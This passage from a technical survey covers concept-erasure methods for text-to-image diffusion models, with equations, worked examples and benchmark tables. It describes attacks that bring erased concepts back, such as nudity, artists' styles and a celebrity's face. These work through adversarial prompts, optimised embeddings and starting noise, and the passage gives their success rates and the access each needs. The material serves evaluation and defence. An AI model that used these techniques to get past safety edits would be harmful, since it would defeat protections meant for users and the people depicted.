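An unlisted neighbour, $(0.8,0.6)$, loses almost a third of its output, which falls from $2.2$ to $1.5$. The edit removed everything that the first number contributed and raised the weight on the second from $1$ to $2.5$ to make up for the listed concept's loss. The neighbour depends more on the first number than the listed concept does, so the increase is too small to make up for its loss. The concept $(0,1)$ has nothing in common with the target and had nothing to lose, so the same increase raises its output from $1$ to $2.5$. An edit can therefore disturb an unlisted concept either because the concept resembles the target or because it resembles something on the list.

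Listed concepts can shift as well. Adding the coordinate directions with a weight of $0.1$ changes the solution to about $(0.26,2.13)$. The target then gives $0.26$ instead of $0$, and the listed concept gives $1.86$ instead of $2.0$. Least squares minimises the total error, so when no solution fits every term exactly, it leaves small errors across all of them.

### Speed and the number of concepts

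In their own tests, Gandikota and colleagues found that UCE removed objects more completely than ESD-u and did less damage to other classes. They used the ten Imagenette classes again, this time without listing any concepts to preserve. After the edits, a classifier recognised the removed class in 2.6 percent of images on average, compared with 12.6 percent for ESD-u. Accuracy on the other classes was 79.8 percent, slightly above the unedited model's 78.2. UCE was weaker on nudity, reducing it by 49 percent on I2P, compared with 64 percent for ESD-u. ESD-x, which also changes only cross-attention, did about as well as UCE.

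The main gain is speed. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, timed several methods on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. UCE took 1.2 seconds, ESD took 3,720 seconds, and the version of Concept Ablation that trains the whole U-Net took 1,400 seconds. UCE also handles many target concepts in one calculation, because each extra concept only adds a term to the sums.

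To find out how many concepts UCE can remove, Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and listed the rest as concepts to keep. They then generated images from COCO captions.

| Artists erased | Artists listed to keep | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
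| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

With up to 100 artists removed, the images still match their captions and look about as photographic as before. However, at 100 artists they change more (LPIPS 0.30) than ESD-u's images do after removing nudity alone (0.23 in the same paper). At 500 artists, the model no longer draws ordinary scenes properly.

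Each additional artist erased in the table is also one fewer protected, so the table alone can't separate the two effects. In another experiment, they erased only 10 artists, and protecting 500 others was enough to leave artists in neither group almost unaffected. But protecting 500 artists didn't stop the model from degrading after 500 erasures, so the number of erasures must matter in itself.

The formula suggests why. The old matrix already meets every requirement to preserve an output, so those requirements never conflict with one another. Each erasure requires a change to the matrix, which can conflict with preserving other concepts because a text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only 768 numbers to distinguish them. Hundreds of artists' names probably have similar embeddings, which would make the conflicts worse.

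Other methods combine the formula with some training to edit more concepts at once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one of them, EMCID, can make more than 1,000 simultaneous modifications. But a modification can be any change to what the model associates with a word, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 1,000 removed concepts.

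### RECE: other embeddings that produce the target

UCE changes the output for particular embeddings, but other embeddings can still produce the target's old output. After the worked edit, for instance, the vector $(0,0.8)$ gives $2.0$, as the target did before. This match is weak evidence because the example has only one row, and the listed concept also gives $2.0$. A real layer has hundreds of rows, and an embedding that reproduces most of the target's old outputs across them is likely to make the model generate the target again.

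Gong and colleagues found such embeddings for nudity. A UCE-edited model answered the prompt "nudity" with landscapes and other unrelated images. They then calculated the embedding $c'$ whose outputs in the edited model come closest to the original outputs for "nudity":

$$c'=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_k W_k^\top W_k\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_k W_k^\top W_{0,k}\Big)c.$$

The sums run over all the key and value matrices, where $W_{0,k}$ is the original version of each matrix and $W_k$ is the edited version. Given $c'$ in place of a prompt, the edited model generated nude images again.

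Their method, RECE, erases $c'$ with the UCE formula, calculates a new $c'$ for the resulting model and repeats. Erasing these embeddings at full size noticeably damaged unrelated images. The term $\lambda I$ limits this damage by keeping $c'$ small, since erasing an embedding close to zero barely changes the matrices. For nudity, the calculated embeddings no longer produced nude images after three rounds of erasure, so Gong and colleagues stopped there. The whole procedure took 3.4 seconds.

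In their I2P test, NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The extra rounds changed ordinary images slightly more, raising FID against the original model's images from 1.82 to 2.82.

RECE removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. In Gong and colleagues' count of explicit body parts, female ones fell from 204 to 8 and male ones from 56 to 10. They attribute the difference to the word used for the edit, "nudity". The edit mostly removes what the model associates with that word, and when they gave the unedited model the prompt "nudity" 60 times, NudeNet found 89 female body parts and one male.

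Deliberate attacks still often worked. Ring-A-Bell, which needs no access to the edited model, succeeded in 13 percent of attempts against RECE and 33 percent against UCE. UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the model's internals, succeeded in 65 percent against RECE and 80 percent against UCE. RECE blocks one calculated embedding per round, but attackers can search for others.

### MACE: other words that carry the target

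An edit aimed only at a concept's own word can also leave information about the concept elsewhere in the prompt. CLIP's text encoder mixes information between tokens, so in "a photo of a puppy" the vectors of other tokens also contain information about the puppy. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector of the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy.

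MACE, short for Mass Concept Erasure, first removes traces of the concept from the surrounding words in a prompt, using a formula much like UCE's. To remove "airplane", it takes prompts containing the word and the same prompts with "sky" in its place. It maps the keys and values of the surrounding words in the first set to those in the second. The key and value of "airplane" itself stay the same at this stage. The formula also aims to preserve the outputs for embeddings from COCO captions.

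Next, MACE trains a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, for each target concept. A LoRA is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix, so training has far fewer numbers to adjust. The original model first generates eight images of the target, and a segmentation model marks where the target appears in them. Training then lowers the attention that those regions pay to the target's tokens:

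$$\min\sum_{i\in S}\sum_l\lVert A^i_{t,l}\odot M\rVert_F^2,$$

where $S$ is the set of the target's tokens, $A^i_{t,l}$ is the attention map of token $i$ in layer $l$ at step $t$, and $M$ is the mask marking the target.

The training focuses on the later denoising steps. In the early steps, a portrait of Bill Clinton is still a vague face that could become anyone's, so changing the predictions then could damage the model's images of everyone else named Bill or Clinton. Lu and colleagues found that this choice mattered most when the targets shared names with people the model should keep.

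In its last stage, MACE combines the adapters by solving another least-squares problem for a single matrix that reproduces each adapter's output on its own target and the original outputs on the COCO embeddings. Averaging the adapters would weaken each one and make them interfere. Lu and colleagues used this method to remove up to 100 concepts at once. They say earlier methods typically handled fewer than five, but the UCE paper also reports 100 removals with little loss of image quality.

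MACE requires a separate training run for each concept. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes it as computationally intensive, and as unusable on autoregressive image models because its training depends on the denoising process. UCE needs only linear projections of the text, so the paper could include it in its comparisons across architectures.

### SPEED and double projections: protecting the list exactly

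Neither RECE nor MACE changes the compromise built into least squares, which lets listed concepts shift a little. *SPEED* (2025) instead restricts the edit to directions that the listed concepts don't use. If the embeddings of those concepts are the columns of a matrix $P$, the change $\Delta W$ must satisfy

$$\Delta W\,P=0.$$

Every listed embedding then gives exactly the same output as before. AlphaEdit had already used this technique, called a null-space constraint, to edit facts in language models.

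Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, combine the same constraint with an automatic choice of anchor. Their first projection takes a set of harmless concepts and finds the combination of their embeddings that lies closest to the target. This becomes the anchor $a$, so the target keeps what it shares with the harmless concepts and loses the rest. The second projection calculates the edit. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that the listed concepts don't use, and let $x=U^\top c$ be the part of the target that lies in those directions. Then

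$$\Delta W=\frac{W_0(a-c)\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,U^\top.$$

In the worked example, the listed concept $(0.6,0.8)$ leaves one free direction, $(0.8,-0.6)$. The target's component along this direction is $0.8$, and the target's output must fall by $2$, so the change is $-2.5\cdot(0.8,-0.6)=(-2,1.5)$. The new row is again $(0,2.5)$, but the method now guarantees that the listed concept's output stays at $2.0$.

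This guarantee requires a larger change to the weights when a listed concept resembles the target. If the listed concept were $(0.96,0.28)$, the target's component along the free direction would be only $0.28$, and the row would have to become about $(0,7.9)$ to bring the target to zero. The unlisted neighbour $(0.8,0.6)$ would then rise from $2.2$ to $4.7$. If the target were a linear combination of the listed concepts, no edit could remove it under this guarantee.

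The projected anchor reduces the problem by requiring a smaller change. Zhang and colleagues also recommend listing only a small set of related concepts, or dropping the least important directions from a long list. Dropping directions leaves more room for the edit but preserves the listed concepts only approximately.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhang and colleagues compared their method, double projections, with UCE and three others on the ten Imagenette classes. A classifier recognised the removed class in an average of 0.8 percent of images after double projections and 7.8 percent after UCE. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell by 2.4 percentage points with double projections and 6.7 with UCE. The difference was smaller for removed artists' styles, which remained in 11.7 percent of images after double projections and 14.5 percent after UCE. Both methods ran in a few seconds.

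Most of UCE's average for objects came from one class, golf balls, which still appeared in 56 percent of Zhang and colleagues' images after erasure. The original UCE paper reports 0.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues counted some similar categories as the same object, such as cassette players and tape players, but that doesn't obviously explain such a large gap for golf balls.

Their own method also didn't preserve everything perfectly. Its guarantee covers only the exact vectors on the list, and a word's vector changes with its position in the prompt and the words around it. A model edited to preserve "church" may therefore still treat the word a little differently in "a church by a lake" than it did before the edit.

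Double projections appeared in April 2026, and newer variants have followed. *Empty SPACE* (May 2026) repeats the closed-form update several times to produce a sparse matrix, one with many zeros.

### UCE, MACE and RECE in the 2026 rerun

*RASteer* tested UCE, MACE and RECE in a shared pipeline, but not SPEED or double projections. The table gives NudeNet's detections on I2P and CLIP's recognition rates in percent.

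| Test | Unedited | UCE | MACE | RECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nudity removed: body parts on I2P | 612 | 130 | 100 | 83 |
| Snoopy removed: **Snoopy** | 98.3 | 82.9 | 62.9 | 46.2 |
| Snoopy removed: Mickey Mouse | 99.6 | 99.6 | 89.2 | 99.6 |
| Snoopy removed: SpongeBob | 99.6 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 89.6 |
| Van Gogh removed: **Van Gogh** | 99.6 | 73.3 | 60.8 | 47.1 |
| Van Gogh removed: Rembrandt | 96.2 | 96.2 | 90.4 | 96.2 |

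On characters and styles, the closed-form methods removed too little of the target concept, whereas ESD-u removed more of Snoopy but badly damaged SpongeBob. UCE hardly affected Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob or Rembrandt, but Snoopy was still recognisable in more than four out of five images. RECE repeats the edit to find and remove whatever survives the first one. It struck a better balance than UCE and roughly halved Snoopy's recognition rate compared with the unedited model, but he was still recognisable in almost half the images.

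MACE removed less of Snoopy than RECE and did more damage to Mickey Mouse. Lu and colleagues designed MACE for large numbers of concepts, so a single character may not be its best case. But it also showed no advantage over RECE when Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob were removed together. Snoopy remained recognisable in 54.6 percent of MACE's images and 42.9 percent of RECE's. Recognition of Pikachu, which both methods were supposed to keep, fell to 79.2 percent with MACE and stayed at 99.2 percent with RECE. MACE's separate adapters might matter more with 100 concepts than with three.

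MACE and RECE both left fewer nudity detections than ESD-u, which left 113. Detections of female breasts fell from 182 in the unedited model to 45 with UCE, 16 with MACE and 5 with RECE, but detections of male genitalia were 7 in the unedited model and 9 after RECE. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that an edit based on the word "nudity" works less well for men.

The rerun contradicts earlier papers on how much UCE changes ordinary images. After removing nudity, UCE had an FID of 72.02 against the original model's images for COCO captions, the worst of all the methods tested. RECE scored 17.36 and ESD-u 20.51. Gong and colleagues had found UCE the least disruptive of the three, with a score of 1.82, compared with 2.82 for RECE and 3.73 for ESD-u.

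Some of the increase may come from using fewer images, which tends to raise FID. That could explain the roughly sixfold increases for RECE and ESD-u in the rerun, but UCE's score rose about fortyfold. RECE also starts with a UCE edit and then changes the same matrices further, so it would be strange for UCE alone to do so much more damage. The two teams most likely used different UCE settings for nudity. If so, UCE's 130 detections also come from an unusually destructive version of the edit, and a gentler version might have left more nudity behind. Gong and colleagues' own count for UCE was higher, at 186.

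## Training against attempts to bring the concept back: AdvUnlearn and STEREO

Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, used UCE to remove garbage trucks from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Afterwards, a plain prompt for a garbage truck never produced one, but an optimiser that chose the text embedding recovered the garbage truck in 92.1 percent of attempts.

A test with ordinary prompts checks only a few phrasings, but the model responds to any vectors that reach its cross-attention layers. A perfect score on those phrasings is therefore weak evidence that other inputs can't bring the concept back.

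### Worst-case attack success rate

Someone who wants a concept back needs only one attack that works, so the most successful attack matters more than the average. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, write this criterion as

$$R(\theta)=\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{A}}A_\pi(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks tried and $A_\pi(\theta)$ is the success rate of attack $\pi$ against the edited model. For example, Saha and colleagues ran three attacks on a model from which AdvUnlearn had removed nudity. They succeeded in 3.1, 5.4 and 67.7 percent of attempts. The average is 25 percent, but the worst-case rate is 67.7 percent.

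Even the worst-case rate, the highest success rate of any single attack tested, is a lower bound on what a determined person could achieve. A new attack could succeed more often, and someone who tries every attack on every prompt will succeed at least as often as someone who uses only the best one.

The tests differ in what the tester may change:

- **The prompt:** Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk.
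- **The text embedding:** Concept Inversion, which many papers call CCE.
- **An input image:** RECALL.
- **The starting noise:** TINA+ and IVO.

The attacks also differ in whether the tester needs the edited model's weights. P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk, CCE, RECALL and IVO need them, but Ring-A-Bell doesn't. A company that runs the model itself and accepts only typed prompts is therefore mainly exposed to attacks like Ring-A-Bell. Publishing the weights makes the others possible too.

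The detector also affects these rates. Saha and colleagues used NudeNet and found that UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from ESD in 44 percent of attempts. *VisualErase* reported only 6 percent using a vision-language model, because NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit images.

### AdvUnlearn: searching and erasing in turn

Adversarial training comes from image classification, where developers make a classifier more robust by attacking it during training and correcting the errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, applied it to concept erasure. Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between an inner search and an outer update:

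$$c_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{c'\text{ near }c}L_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c'),$$

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c_{\text{adv}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,r)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,r)\rVert^2\right].$$

The inner search looks for a slightly altered prompt that makes the current model generate the target $c$ again, and the loss $L_{\text{atk}}$ is low when a prompt does this. The outer update then applies ESD's loss to that prompt. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, preserves other images by penalising any change in the predictions for a set of retained prompts $r$.

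Suppose the model no longer draws Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him, but an altered prompt still gives the prediction $(1,1.8)$, close to the original $(1,2)$. The inner search finds that prompt, and the outer update pushes the prediction's second number below zero. If this also moves the prediction for "Monet" from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0.4)$, the preservation term adds $0.6^2\gamma=0.36\gamma$ to the loss, which pushes that prediction back toward $(1,1)$. The next search starts from the updated model.

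In strict min-max training, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. AdvUnlearn uses a looser form, usually called bilevel optimisation, in which the attacker and defender can have different losses.

The preservation term matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues first tried adversarial training with ESD's loss alone. This lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity from 73.2 percent with ordinary ESD to 43.5 percent, but worsened FID from 18.18 to 26.48 (the unedited model's FID was 16.70). The researchers suggest that ESD's loss can't preserve image quality under adversarial training because it has no term to protect other images.

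AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder instead of the U-Net. Zhang and colleagues found that this made the model more robust and gave a better balance between robustness and image quality, perhaps because every typed prompt passes through the encoder. However, the U-Net is unchanged, so attacks that don't depend on text still act on the original image generator. Anyone with the model files can also put the standard encoder back.

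The main drawback is time. Li and colleagues measured 53.3 hours to remove "parachute" with AdvUnlearn on V100 graphics cards, compared with 3.5 hours for ESD and 1.4 seconds for UCE. AdvUnlearn changed less than 1 percent of the model's parameters, so the repeated searches probably account for most of the time.

### STEREO: searching first, then erasing once

*Receler* (2023), which predates AdvUnlearn, adds small adapter networks after the cross-attention layers and trains them against adversarial prompts. *R.A.C.E* (2024), usually written RACE, also adds adversarial training to concept erasure.

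*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for vulnerabilities from the final removal. The first stage, "search thoroughly enough", alternates between finding inputs that revive the target and erasing them. The second stage, "robustly erase once", removes the target in a single round of fine-tuning, with an anchor concept in the loss to limit damage to other images. In AdvUnlearn, by contrast, the alternating updates produce the final model.

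STEREO also changes a different part of the model from AdvUnlearn. Li and colleagues count 816 million affected parameters for STEREO, the same as for ESD, and 7 million for AdvUnlearn. STEREO still took only 2.7 hours in their test.

Saha and colleagues compared these methods under attacks on the prompt and on the text embedding. The table gives the success rates in percent for UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE.

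| Method | Nudity: prompt | Nudity: embedding | Van Gogh: prompt | Van Gogh: embedding | Garbage truck: prompt | Garbage truck: embedding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 82.2 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 65.5 | 92.0 | 97.1 |
| ESD | 44.2 | 86.1 | 35.9 | 27.2 | 40.0 | 93.8 |
| RACE | 32.2 | 84.0 | 2.8 | 95.5 | 15.9 | 92.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 5.4 | 67.7 | 4.0 | 54.9 | 2.0 | 91.3 |
| STEREO | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

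AdvUnlearn and STEREO resist the prompt attack about equally well, but only STEREO also resists the embedding attack. For Van Gogh, RACE and AdvUnlearn are more vulnerable to the embedding attack than ESD, which has no adversarial training. *VisualErase* reports the same ordering for AdvUnlearn (44 percent) and ESD (8 percent). Training against one kind of input can therefore leave a model no safer, or even less safe, against another.

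STEREO is also vulnerable to attacks that bypass text. In *VisualErase*, the text-free attack TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style from STEREO in 46 percent of attempts, nudity in 47.5 percent and Taylor Swift's face in 94 percent. None of the six attacks on prompts and embeddings ever recovered her face.

### Embeddings and starting noise in M-ErasureBench

People also train embeddings for ordinary purposes, such as making a model draw their own dog or product, and image editors often compute a starting noise from an existing picture so that they can regenerate it with changes. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested in *M-ErasureBench* whether such inputs bring back removed concepts. They removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as "airplane" and "cat", from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to look for them in the generated images.

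The table gives the percentage of images that contained the removed class. The tester had access to either the edited model's weights or only the original model's.

| Input | Weights used | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain prompt | none | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | original | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding | original | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding | edited | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
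| Starting noise, empty prompt | original | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Starting noise, empty prompt | edited | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

With Receler's adversarial training, the adversarial prompts brought the concept back no more often than plain ones. The training also helped against learned embeddings, but hardly at all against attacks through the starting noise when the tester had the edited weights.

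The starting-noise results are harder to interpret because Weng and colleagues computed the noise from a picture that already showed the target, so the noise contains information about that picture. With an empty prompt, the model may reconstruct the picture, which doesn't prove that it could have drawn the target unaided. This would also explain UCE's very high rates, because UCE changes only how the model processes text and should behave almost like the original model when the prompt is empty.

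Weng and colleagues also propose a remedy, IRECE, which finds the region showing the target during generation and replaces it with fresh noise. In the tests with starting noise and the edited weights, IRECE reduced the rates to 35.1 percent for ESD, 54.4 percent for UCE and 42.2 percent for Receler. But anyone with those weights could skip this step.

### CeFlune and its comparison under five attacks

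Li and colleagues developed an attack, IVO, which changes the starting noise but keeps the prompt, and a defence, CeFlune. The defence is based on an idea from brain imaging, where researchers compare activity during a task with activity at rest. CeFlune records how each linear module responds throughout generation, once with a prompt for the target and once with an empty prompt. It selects the modules whose two response curves are not significantly correlated. For "parachute", it selected only six modules, which contain about 1 percent of the model's parameters.

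It then fine-tunes those modules to move the prediction for the target in the opposite direction from the prompt's contribution, as ESD does. Further loss terms preserve the part of the prediction unrelated to that direction, penalize any return towards the target, and keep the selected modules' responses close to what they were with an empty prompt.

The choice of modules seems to matter. When Li and colleagues trained the same number of randomly chosen modules, IVO succeeded in 88.6 percent of attempts, compared with 43.5 percent against CeFlune. The random versions also removed the target less well on ordinary prompts.

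The main comparison covers six concepts removed from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including nudity, Van Gogh's style and "church". Each attack used 80 prompts per concept. The table gives average attack success rates in percent for six of the nine erasure methods.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL | IVO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ESD | 18.5 | 6.9 | 58.1 | 85.6 | 94.2 |
| UCE | 23.3 | 17.1 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 86.5 |
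| RECE | 4.8 | 11.5 | 55.9 | 66.5 | 61.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.7 | 3.3 | 25.7 | 62.1 | 57.5 |
| STEREO | 2.9 | 2.9 | 24.8 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| CeFlune | 0.0 | 3.3 | 26.6 | 45.0 | 43.5 |

CeFlune has the lowest worst-case rate, at 45.0 percent, followed by STEREO at 59.6 and AdvUnlearn at 62.1. However, the same researchers designed both CeFlune and IVO, one of the five attacks. Without IVO, CeFlune's worst-case rate remains 45.0 percent but STEREO's falls to 50.2, which narrows the gap from 15 percentage points to 5. On the three prompt attacks, CeFlune, STEREO and AdvUnlearn are practically tied.

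IVO's rates also can't be compared directly with single-image rates, because the attack generates 30 images for each prompt and succeeds if the detector finds the target in any of them. ESD left the target in 14 percent of single images from ordinary prompts, so 30 ordinary tries would probably bring it back for many prompts without any attack. P4D, by contrast, looks unusually weak here. It recovered the target from UCE in only 17 percent of attempts, although plain prompts produced it in 31 percent of images. The low P4D rates may therefore be due more to how poorly the attack ran in this test than to the methods' resistance.

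### Does robustness cost image quality?

Several papers claim that making a model more resistant to attacks worsens its other images. *SuMa* (2025) makes this criticism of STEREO, and the figures in *VisualErase* support it. Removing Van Gogh's style with STEREO raised the model's FID from 14.0 to 15.8. Removing Taylor Swift raised it from 14.0 to 18.3 and lowered the CLIP score from 26.6 to 24.6.

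How much the training harms other images seems to depend on the concept removed. AdvUnlearn had an FID of 14.1 after removing Van Gogh's style, so general image quality hardly changed. After removing nudity, its FID was 15.4 and its CLIP score fell to 24.1. Nudity is harder to separate from ordinary pictures of people, and Saha and colleagues show examples in which models no longer produced a proper image for "A photo of a person" after several methods had removed nudity.

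Some newer papers claim to avoid damaging other images. *SuMa* represents the target and a similar reference concept as two sets of directions, or subspaces, and maps the first onto the second, so that a garbage truck, for example, becomes a semi-trailer truck. The paper claims an attack success rate comparable to STEREO's with less damage to other images.

Saha and colleagues' own method, PARSE, removes target directions from the cross-attention values while protecting directions used by retained words. It then searches for embeddings that revive the target, but removes a new direction only if enough of it lies outside the protected ones. In the nudity test, PARSE and STEREO both had a worst-case rate of 5.4 percent, but PARSE's FID was 14.24, close to the unedited model's 14.23, while STEREO's was 16.71. PARSE also did well against CCE, but CCE is based on textual inversion, the technique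 PARSE uses to search for embeddings, so this partly tests PARSE on a kind of attack it was already built to resist.

*VisualErase* trains the model on pairs of images, one showing the target concept and the other an edited copy without it. The model learns to turn a noisy version of the first into the second, with either the original prompt or an empty one. The training requires no search for attacks. The worst-case success rate across seven attacks was 0 percent for Van Gogh, 0.1 percent for nudity and 8 percent for Taylor Swift. After removing Van Gogh's style, the model's FID was 14.7, better than STEREO's. As with CeFlune, largely the same researchers developed the defence and the attack against which it stands out most, which here is TINA+.

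In the ablations in *VisualErase*, training only with the original prompts left TINA+ with a 66 percent success rate. Adding the empty prompt reduced that rate to zero but left FID at 22.0. Adding a preservation term then lowered FID to 14.7 and kept TINA+ at zero. Together with Zhang and colleagues' failed first attempt, these results suggest that much of the damage from training for robustness is avoidable and comes from not adequately protecting other images.

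But these FID values come from COCO captions, which rarely mention concepts related to the removed one. Li and colleagues checked five other painters' styles after removing Van Gogh's. A classifier failed to recognise the requested style in 6.2 percent of the unedited model's images, 12.8 percent of UCE's and 37.0 percent of ESD's. The two robust methods fell between UCE and ESD, at 22.8 percent for CeFlune and 27.2 percent for AdvUnlearn. CeFlune's images of these styles also matched their prompts much less closely, with a CLIP score of 24.9, compared with 31.5 for the unedited model and 29.9 for AdvUnlearn.

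## Suppressing sparse features: SAeUron

ESD, UCE and STEREO change the model's weights, and it is hard to tell what else those weights were doing. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) leaves the weights alone and changes the activations during generation. It trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that represents each activation vector as a few active features out of many thousands. If a feature represents cats and little else, suppressing it should remove cats while leaving most other content unchanged. Users can also check what a feature responds to before suppressing it.

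### Training the autoencoder

Each number in an activation vector usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so changing it affects all of them. An SAE spreads the same information over a much longer vector in which nearly every entry is zero, in the hope that each entry will correspond to one recognisable concept.

To decide where to apply SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja switched off Stable Diffusion's cross-attention blocks one at a time. Switching off one block damaged objects the most, and switching off the next removed almost all of the style. They trained a separate autoencoder on the output of each block, which is a 16 by 16 grid with a vector of 1,280 numbers at every position. Each vector at each of 50 denoising steps is one training example. The images came from 81,600 prompts that combined 80 sentences for each of 20 objects with 50 styles.

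For an activation vector $x$, the encoder and decoder are

$$z=\text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\right),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation and multiplies the result by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which gives 20,480 values, one per feature. The top-k step, with $k=32$, keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$ in the original activation space, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their values.

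Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, plus a small term that brings long-inactive features back into use. During training, the limit of 32 applies to the average over a batch, so a detailed part of the image can use more features than an empty background. The trained autoencoders left unexplained 18 percent of the variance in the object block and 20 percent in the style block. The loss uses no concept labels, though the prompts name every concept that the method later removes.

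### Finding a concept's features

Cywiński and Deja compare how active each feature is with and without the target. Let $\mu(i,t,D_c)$ be the average value of feature $i$ at step $t$ over images that contain the target $c$, and $\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})$ its average over images that don't. The score is

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_j\mu(j,t,D_c)}-\frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j\mu(j,t,D_{\neg c})},$$

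apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose there are three features, with averages of $(4,1,5)$ on cat images and $(0,4,6)$ on the others. Both sets add up to 10, so the scores are $0.4$, $-0.3$ and $-0.1$. The first feature has the highest score, so it is the one to suppress. The third is the most active on cat images, but it is even more active on the others, so suppressing it would harm images of other things too.

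The method selects only the highest-scoring features, one per step for each style and an average of 1.9 for each object.

These few features seem to track their concepts. Cywiński and Deja found that a nearest-neighbour classifier given only the selected features could identify the object at most denoising steps, even when the features came from the part of the computation that doesn't use the prompt. On heat maps, the features for "butterfly" were active on the butterfly whatever the style or background. Because SAEs can detect concepts, they are also useful for auditing edited models.

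### Reversing them during generation

At every denoising step, SAeUron encodes the block's output, changes the selected features and decodes the result for the next block. A selected feature changes only where its value $z_i$ exceeds its average over all images. The new value is

$$\tilde z_i=\gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,z_i,\qquad \gamma_c<0.$$

The decoder's reconstruction is imperfect, so SAeUron adds the original reconstruction error back. The imperfect parts then cancel, and the whole edit reduces to

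$$\tilde x=x+\sum_{i\in F_c}(\tilde z_i-z_i)\,d_i,$$

where $F_c$ is the set of features that change. SAeUron therefore pushes the activation along one or two fixed directions, at the places where it detects the concept.

Because the factor is negative, it pushes the feature's value well past zero. As an invented example, suppose the cat feature has the value 3 at some position and averages 4 on cat images. With $\gamma_c=-1$, the new value is $-12$, so the activation moves 15 units along the feature's direction, although 3 would be enough to cancel the feature. With $\gamma_c=-30$, the value chosen for cats, it would move 363 units. Smaller feature values would give a gentler push. Cywiński and Deja used $-1$ for every style but tuned the factor separately for each object, between $-1$ and $-30$.

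### UnlearnCanvas

Cywiński and Deja claimed state-of-the-art results on UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 benchmark that combines 50 styles, such as Van Gogh and Watercolor, with 20 objects, such as towers and sandwiches. The benchmark supplies a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on these styles and objects, along with classifiers that recognise them. All test prompts have the same form as "An image of Dogs in Cartoon style."

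There are three accuracies. Suppose the target is the Van Gogh style:

- **Unlearning accuracy** is the share of images from Van Gogh prompts that the classifier does not label as Van Gogh.
- **In-domain retain accuracy** is the share of images in the other styles that still show the requested style.
- **Cross-domain retain accuracy** is the share of images that still show the requested object.

When the target is an object, other objects are in-domain and styles are cross-domain. In-domain retention roughly tests whether the model can still generate concepts related to the target.

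The table gives these accuracies in percent for SAeUron and five of the nine methods in the original comparison. SPM adds small linear adapters to the model's layers.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
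| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 | 71.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 |
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |

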